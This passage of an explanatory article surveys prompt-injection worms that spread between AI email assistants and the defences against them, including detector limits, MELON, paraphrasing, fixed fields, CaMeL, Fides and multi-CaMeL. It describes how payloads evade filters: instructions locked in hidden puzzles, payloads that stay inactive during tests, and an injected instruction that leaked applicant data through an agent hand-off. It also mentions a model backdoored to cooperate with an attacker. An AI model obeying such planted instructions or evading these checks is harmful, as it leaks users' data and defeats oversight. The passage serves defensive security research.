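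The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 = 7 × 11. This tells them that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use a number too large for anyone to factor and far more squarings. The proof assumes that solvers without the factors can't save much time, even with many computers working in parallel.

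Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to lock an instruction, then hide the result in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter with much less time can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The result shows that no such filter works for some models, but the researchers had to construct such a model. It looks for a puzzle in every prompt it receives, which they concede may be contrived. They reply that security weaknesses often seem artificial until someone exploits them, citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Still, ordinary email assistants don't look for hidden puzzles, and an attacker who asked one to do so would have to put the request in plain view. For the payload to spread, each agent would also have to lock the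 instruction again in new wording, because an overlap check could catch an exact copy.

Some real detectors, such as Prompt Guard, have far less computing power than the model they guard. This theorem doesn't apply to a judge as large as the agent, because the judge doesn't have that disadvantage. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a capable and trustworthy filter would use the untrusted model at all. The question is fair in their setting, where the model itself is under suspicion. In an email system, the defender usually trusts the model but not the mail, so using a second copy of the model as a judge makes more sense, although the judge can be fooled too.

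A second theorem, on filtering outputs, covers filters that have more time than the model. It defines harm using a puzzle that takes too long for either the model or the filter to solve, so in effect the harm becomes apparent only in the outside world. This definition might fit a business plan whose bad consequences nobody can foresee, but it fits a payload poorly, because the next agent has to understand the payload soon after receiving it. A filter with as much time and information as that agent could solve any puzzle the agent could.

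In the strongest versions of the prompt theorem, even a filter with considerably more computing power than the model can fail if the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's messages. But the model then has to cooperate with the attacker, perhaps because someone tampered with its training. This is a different threat from an honest assistant reading a hostile email.

### A perfect score on the wrong question

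Limits on testing detectors can matter even when nothing in principle prevents building them. Xiao proves that a detector can perfectly rank texts by a label based on wording and still have any AUC from 0 to 1 when scored on the behaviour that matters.

For example, each text could have a score chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The wording label is positive whenever the score is above one half, perhaps because those texts contain a known phrase. The detector uses the same score, so every positive text outranks every negative one and the AUC is 1.

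Suppose the behavioural label, which records whether later agents follow the instruction, agrees with the wording label for a random 60% of texts and is the opposite for the rest. Then 60% of the functional copies score in the upper half and 40% in the lower half, while 40% of the texts that don't work score in the upper half and 60% in the lower half. Pairing a random functional copy with a random text that doesn't work gives four cases, depending on which half each one scores in.

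| Functional copy's score | Other text's score | Share of pairs | Chance that the functional copy scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | Lower half | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1 |
| Upper half | Upper half | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 1/2 |
| Lower half | Lower half | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 1/2 |
| Lower half | Upper half | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 |

The behavioural AUC is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.60, although the detector, the texts and the perfect wording AUC haven't changed. If the labels agree for a share *a* of texts, the same sum gives

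$$a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)a = a$$

At *a* = 0, the detector ranks every harmless text above every functional copy. But disagreement between the labels doesn't always lower the behavioural AUC. If the functional copies are exactly the texts that score above 0.75, the labels disagree for a quarter of texts and the behavioural AUC is still 1.

The proposition shows that a high wording AUC alone can't guarantee a high behavioural AUC, but not how a real detector will perform. Xiao also gives a condition under which a good result does carry over, based on two comparisons of detector scores. One is between functional copies and texts with the wording label, and the other is between texts that aren't functional copies and texts without the wording label. If the probability of any set of scores differs by at most 0.05 in each comparison, the two AUCs can differ by at most 0.10.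 A wording AUC of 0.998, like DonkeyRail's, would then guarantee a behavioural AUC of at least 0.898. A tester needs both labels for the same texts to check the condition.

Psychologists call this kind of problem criterion contamination. Xiao mentions a parallel in malware research. A program called AVClass sorts malware samples into families using the labels antivirus products give them, and it did substantially worse on a collection whose families came from expert reports. The collections also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

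### The same text under two policies

Xiao's second proposition does not rely on puzzles or probability distributions. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send Ben a summary of a client's contact details. Her company's policy allows this if Ben is on the client's team and forbids it otherwise. If the detector receives only the request, the old emails and the draft, the allowed and forbidden cases may look identical.

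A detector that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong in one of them. Answering at random doesn't help. If it answers "allowed" with probability *p* and the two situations are equally common, its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Xiao wrote 64 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same task, contact details and reply but opposite policies. A detector without access to the policy got 64 of the 128 cases right, and one that looked up the policy got all 128 right. The way the pairs were built guarantees these results, so the results illustrate the proof rather than test a working detector.

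More computing power can't solve this problem, because the missing fact isn't in the text. But we can't tell from this argument how common such cases are. If 2% of drafts belonged to evenly balanced pairs of this kind, a text-only detector could still classify 99% of all drafts correctly by guessing on that 2% and getting the rest right.

The argument no longer applies if the detector is given the policy, and some systems enforce policies directly without classifying text. A detector that has the policy may still apply it wrongly. It must also get the policy from a reliable source, since an attacker can write an email that claims to state company policy.

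### Worst cases and ordinary mail

These arguments leave a lot of room for useful detectors. A filter that misjudges infinitely many texts might misjudge only texts that nobody would ever send. Amer and colleagues say that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. They suggest setting an acceptable error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, rather than demanding that a system never produce a certain kind of output.

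That standard has to include the adversary because an attacker looks for the detector's errors. A detector with very few errors on average may still fail against someone who can query it, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. However, a text that the detector misjudges is only useful to the attacker if it also gets retrieved, makes the agent act, and survives rewording by models the attacker doesn't control. None of these arguments proves that such texts must exist for every detector. The failures measured so far seem to have more ordinary causes, and the participants in Nasr's competition succeeded without time-lock puzzles.

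False alarms are harder to dismiss for prompts than they were for viruses. Chess and White could dismiss them because the programs wrongly flagged were strange ones that no one used. Spinellis wondered whether viruses might eventually vary so much that scanners would have to flag many legitimate files too. Email assistants already face a similar problem, because a reworded payload can look like an ordinary request between colleagues.

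## What can be done without recognising the text?

A reworded payload can look like an ordinary request between colleagues, so controlling what the payload does may work better than examining its wording. A defender can test a text on a spare agent, strip it down before passing it on, or limit what the next agent may do after reading it.

### Trying a draft on an isolated agent

Xiao's relay suggests a possible behavioural test. Before an assistant sends a draft, a program gives the draft to a test agent with an invented mailbox and dummy tools, which record every call without carrying it out. The test agent also gets an unrelated task, such as confirming a dentist's appointment. If it also tries to forward something, or adds a paragraph that nobody asked for, the draft may be the cause. The program can repeat the task without the draft to see whether the odd behaviour disappears.

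Xiao knew what to look for, because every working copy made agents add seven to a ticket number. A defender usually doesn't know, and ordinary mail is full of requests. Given "please tell your team the meeting moves to three on Friday", the test agent might well try to pass the message on. A longer test would help, in which the program gives the first test agent's reply to a second one with another unrelated task. A harmless request should rarely reach the second agent's reply, but a self-replicating prompt has to reach it to spread.

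Watching only the agent that wrote the draft would miss some payloads. In one of Luna's 19 functional chains, the first agent passed the procedure on without doing the sum itself.

The choice of test model matters too. Sol followed none of Xiao's texts, so a test that used Sol would probably have passed the copies that worked on Luna. A single run isn't reliable either, since only seven of the 13 variants that worked in Xiao's earlier run worked again in the main one. If a payload works in a test with probability *q*, it gets through *k* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. A payload that works half the time would get through three tests one time in eight. A payload that works 10% of the time would get through 73% of the time, but it would need more than ten contacts per agent to keep spreading.

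For an office that writes 10,000 drafts a day, three tests with two agents each would require 60,000 extra agent runs. Testing a random 1% of drafts would reduce that to about 600. This can't stop individual copies, but it can reveal an outbreak. If 300 drafts carried a payload that the test reliably detects, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

A payload may pass any of these tests if it acts only under a certain condition, such as after a set date, for a particular recipient, or when the user asks about invoices. If one task in 100 meets the condition, a tester needs about 300 different tasks for a 95% chance of triggering the payload at least once. A payload with such a rare condition would also spread slowly, because few real tasks would trigger it. A payload is more dangerous if its condition is nearly always met in ordinary use but never in the test.

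### Running the agent again without the user's request

MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, has this weakness. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *MELON* that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent again with a neutral task, such as writing a summary, and stops the original run if the agent is about to make a tool call that closely resembles one from the neutral run.

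MELON compares the calls by turning each into a short description, embedding it, and checking whether the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. It keeps the calls from all earlier neutral runs, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it starts on the attacker's.

The researchers tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in a simulated bank, office, travel agency and Slack workspace. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the strongest of four standard attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time with no defence and 1.0% with MELON. When there was no attack, MELON reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. Its extra runs roughly doubled the cost of using the model.

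MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions it would find elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue, fairly, that these tasks are real security risks, but people also want assistants to do this kind of work.

MELON has a more basic gap against a worm that travels in the text of emails, because it compares emails by recipient and ignores the body. The Morris II payload changes only the body of an email that the user wanted to send anyway. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 48 worked through the agent's text rather than a tool call. Comparing the text as well raised the strongest attack's success rate from 1.0% to 17.3%. Two hijacked runs may make the same call but word their replies differently, which lowers the similarity between them.

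The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with *n* neutral tasks, which averages their similarity scores and raises an alarm above a threshold *θ*. If attacks have an expected score of *μ*, the chance of missing one is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With *μ* = 0.7, *θ* = 0.5 and 100 neutral tasks, this comes to e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't match its formula.) But the bound assumes that the 100 tests fail independently. If a payload stays inactive whenever the user's real request is missing, all 100 tests will miss it.

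Nasr and colleagues used conditional attacks of this kind to reach their 95% success rate against MELON, and participants in their competition found another 69 successful injections. A test with realistic, varied tasks would probably be harder to evade than one that always asks for a summary, because a payload that stayed inactive during those tasks would also stay inactive during much of ordinary use.

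### Rewriting a message before passing it on

A defender can also have a model paraphrase or summarise every message before another agent reads it. This should break payloads that depend on exact wording, such as strings of apparent gibberish, and those that need a web address or file name the paraphrase leaves out. It works less well on payloads that work through their meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. For example, a paraphrase such as "Let colleagues know we now gather Friday at 3" is still a request to pass information on.

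Earlier results suggest that rewriting is an unreliable filter. Zha and Wang's tuned payloads kept more of their intent through paraphrase and summary than untuned ones, and Zhan and colleagues defeated a paraphrasing defence. A filter that paraphrases incoming mail could even make a failed payload work. In Xiao's earlier run, none of the 12 unchanged texts produced a working copy, but six of their paraphrases did.

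A rewrite that reports what the sender asked for might be safer than one that restates the request, since only one of Xiao's 12 indirect quotations worked. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and Luna wrote the quotations as test texts for DonkeyRail. Summaries have a further problem, because a request for action is often the main point of a message, which a summary should keep.

The model that rewrites the text also has to read it, and may obey any hostile instructions it contains. Without tools, the worst the model can do is write a bad paraphrase, but that could contain the payload. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that filters and rewriters generally depend on what a model has learned and so offer no firm guarantee. Rewriting also removes the shared wording that an overlap check needs, so a defender who uses both should run the check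 first.

### Reducing a message to fixed fields

A stricter method removes the free text. For example, a program could let a model report only the type of message (new meeting, changed meeting, cancelled meeting or other), a day of the week and an hour. The meeting notice becomes "changed meeting, Friday, 15", and the program builds the next message from a template. The program can enforce this format with constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit it. Even if the model obeyed a hidden instruction, it would have no free text in which to pass the instruction on.

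The fields allow 4 × 7 × 24 = 672 different reports, or about 9 bits. A free-text message of 100 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, can carry about 1,660 bits.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in Fides, a system from Microsoft. Fides ranks output types by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A security policy can then let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email but not on free text drawn from it.

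Fixed fields leave no room for an instruction, but a hostile email can still cause the model to report a false value, such as the wrong day. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related problem called branch steering, in which an attacker influences the reported data so that the agent takes a harmful path within a legitimate plan. Even a one-bit field can spread a worm if it determines whether the agent forwards the original email, because that email contains the full payload. A field for notes or comments would again leave room for an instruction, because it allows free text.

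The method suits messages whose contents a designer can predict, such as appointments, invoices and delivery dates, but it can't handle a letter of complaint or an explanation of why a project is late.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Much office mail has to remain free text. CaMeL and Fides let an agent work with such text but limit the actions the text can trigger based on where it came from, so neither has to decide whether the text is malicious.

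CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on a design that software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In his design, a privileged model can use tools but receives only the user's request. Untrusted text goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by labels such as "email summary 1" and never receives their contents.

That still leaves a weakness, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to find Ben's address in her last email and send him a reminder. A hostile email can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL deals with this in four steps:

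1. The privileged model turns Anna's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract the address.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from an untrusted email stays untrusted.
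4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. It might send the reminder at once if the address is a known one, and otherwise ask Anna.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can't send instructions back to the planning model. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison also worries that users who receive too many approval requests will start approving everything.

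Fides uses similar records, but its planner chooses one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance. Each piece of data has one label for trust and another for permitted readers. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

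When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides hides it in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending money.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. With Fides but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open the hidden text and follow instructions in it. With the checks on, none succeeded. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers ruled them out after inspecting them by hand.

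The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o and o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model, completed when there was no attack. The last row is the average across the four settings, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Setting | GPT-4o, unprotected | GPT-4o, Fides with policies | o1, unprotected | o1, Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (40 tasks) | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
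| Travel agency (20) | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Bank (16) | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack (21) | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| All 97 tasks | 82% | 52% | 81% | 62% |

According to the paper's summary, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. That basic agent was under the same policies, which stop it from doing much after it has read any untrusted text. Fides's completion rate was about 30 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's with GPT-4o and 19 points lower with o1.

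A better model helps only with some of these failures. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened a variable unnecessarily, and o1 made fewer of these mistakes. Other tasks fail by design, because the planner has to read untrusted data before it can decide what to do. More than 40% of tasks in the bank and Slack settings require this. For example, if a user asks the agent to read a bill and follow its instructions, the policy has to block the payment.

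CaMeL seems to interfere more with harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL needed an adapter to run on the benchmark, which may account for some of the failures. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same trade-off in its own runs. CaMeL blocked every attack with policies on, but it completed far fewer tasks than with policies off, when 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded.

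*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a similar design kept up to 57% of the original performance on tasks that require operating a computer through its screen.

### When the free text still has to go out

None of these experiments used a self-replicating prompt, and the Morris II worm exposes a gap in the protection. Suppose Anna asks for an email to Ben, and her assistant retrieves the hostile message along with nine others. Fides hides all ten from the planner, but the quarantined model has to read them to write the draft, and it may copy the payload and some private details into the draft. The planner then sends the draft to Ben, as Anna asked, without ever having seen the text.

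The policy that Costa and colleagues used for sending email would probably allow the assistant to send Ben the hostile draft. It normally allows a message only if the recipient is permitted to read everything the message draws on, but it makes an exception when the decision to send came from a trusted request. Without the exception, the policy would block the hostile draft, because Ben wasn't a recipient of the attacker's email. It would also block every honest reply that drew on an old email Ben hadn't received, so the assistant would be of little use for replying to him.

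Costa and colleagues say that Fides doesn't stop attacks that only change text. Their example is an injection that makes a travel assistant recommend a particular hotel, which does limited harm because a person reads the answer, but with a worm, another assistant reads it. Fides still marks such text as untrusted, so a program could warn the user or block it.

If Ben's assistant also treats incoming mail as untrusted, the payload can't make it delete files or write to new addresses. This would also stop Zhang and colleagues' worm at its first step, because that worm has to write itself into an instruction file. The Morris II payload could still spread through emails that users request, even if every assistant followed its rules.

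The protection can fail entirely if one agent passes text to another without its label. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which one agent gives tasks to the other two. They asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated everything in a request as trusted and sent both the Slack message and the email.

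Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses one channel for instructions and another for untrusted data, so text keeps its label as it passes between agents. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the main reason to prefer multi-CaMeL is the three-agent example. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. The experiments cover agents run by a single operator. Two companies that exchange mail would have to agree on such labels or treat all outside mail as untrusted.

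Checking who sent a message doesn't solve the problem either. Leong tested a program outside the model that checks whether a record has a valid signature and whether an action is within the limits of a permission. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, repeated or unsigned records. In another 600 trials, agents tried 83 times to delete a file outside their permitted area, and the program blocked every attempt. These results show that the checks work as intended, but provide little evidence of how well they would stop a determined attacker. But when the request came from an agent with a valid permission, deletions within the permitted area went ahead in 31 of 42 trials.

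After the first hop, a worm's payload reaches Ben in an email that Anna's assistant sent from her real account. A signature can prove that the assistant sent the email, but not that Anna wanted the instruction in it. The text alone can't show whether she did, either.

### How many copies a check has to stop

As the earlier branching calculation showed, a defence that misses some copies can still end an outbreak. If *R* is the number of others that each infected agent would infect without a check (*kp* in that calculation), and a check stops a share *r* of the copies, spread continues only if

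$$R(1-r) > 1$$

so *R* has to be above 1/(1 − *r*). With DonkeyRail's recall of 57.9% at its default threshold in Xiao's main run, an outbreak would need an *R* above about 2.4. At the stricter threshold meant to reduce false alarms, recall was 5.3% and the figure drops to about 1.06, which is hardly better than no check.

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. The 57.9% comes from 19 working copies, and Xiao's interval of 35% to 77% would put the limit between about 1.5 and 4.3. Nobody has measured *R* for an email assistant in real use. Zhang and colleagues guessed five contacts per cycle, which gave values of 4.2 and 2.0 for two models, one above the limit of 2.4 and one below it.

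Recall also overstates *r* when a check only warns people. If users ignored half the warnings, or only half the assistants ran the check, *r* would fall to about 29% and the limit to about 1.4.

The formula assumes that the check stops the same share of copies at every hop. In an outbreak with several wordings, the copies that get through are mostly the ones the check is worst at catching. Suppose an outbreak starts with 1,000 copies and *R* is 2. The check stops 80% of the 700 copies with a common wording and 7% of the 300 with a rarer one, so its average recall is about 58%.

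| Hop | Common wording | Rarer wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 280 | 558 | 838 |
| 2 | 112 | 1,038 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,930 | 1,975 |

The outbreak shrinks at first, as the formula predicts for an *R* of 2, then grows by 37% at the second hop and 72% at the third. By the third hop, the check would stop only about 9% of the copies in circulation. A defender who measured recall on the first day would wrongly conclude that the outbreak was ending.

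Heavy rewording at every hop would weaken this effect, as it did in the earlier example of selection. An attacker could produce the same shift before the first hop by testing different wordings.

Fixed fields lower *R* by removing free text, whatever its wording. No variant of the payload gets through them more easily than another, so they don't select for variants that evade them. But they protect only the messages that use them, and a payload could still spread through any other channel where the agents exchange free text.
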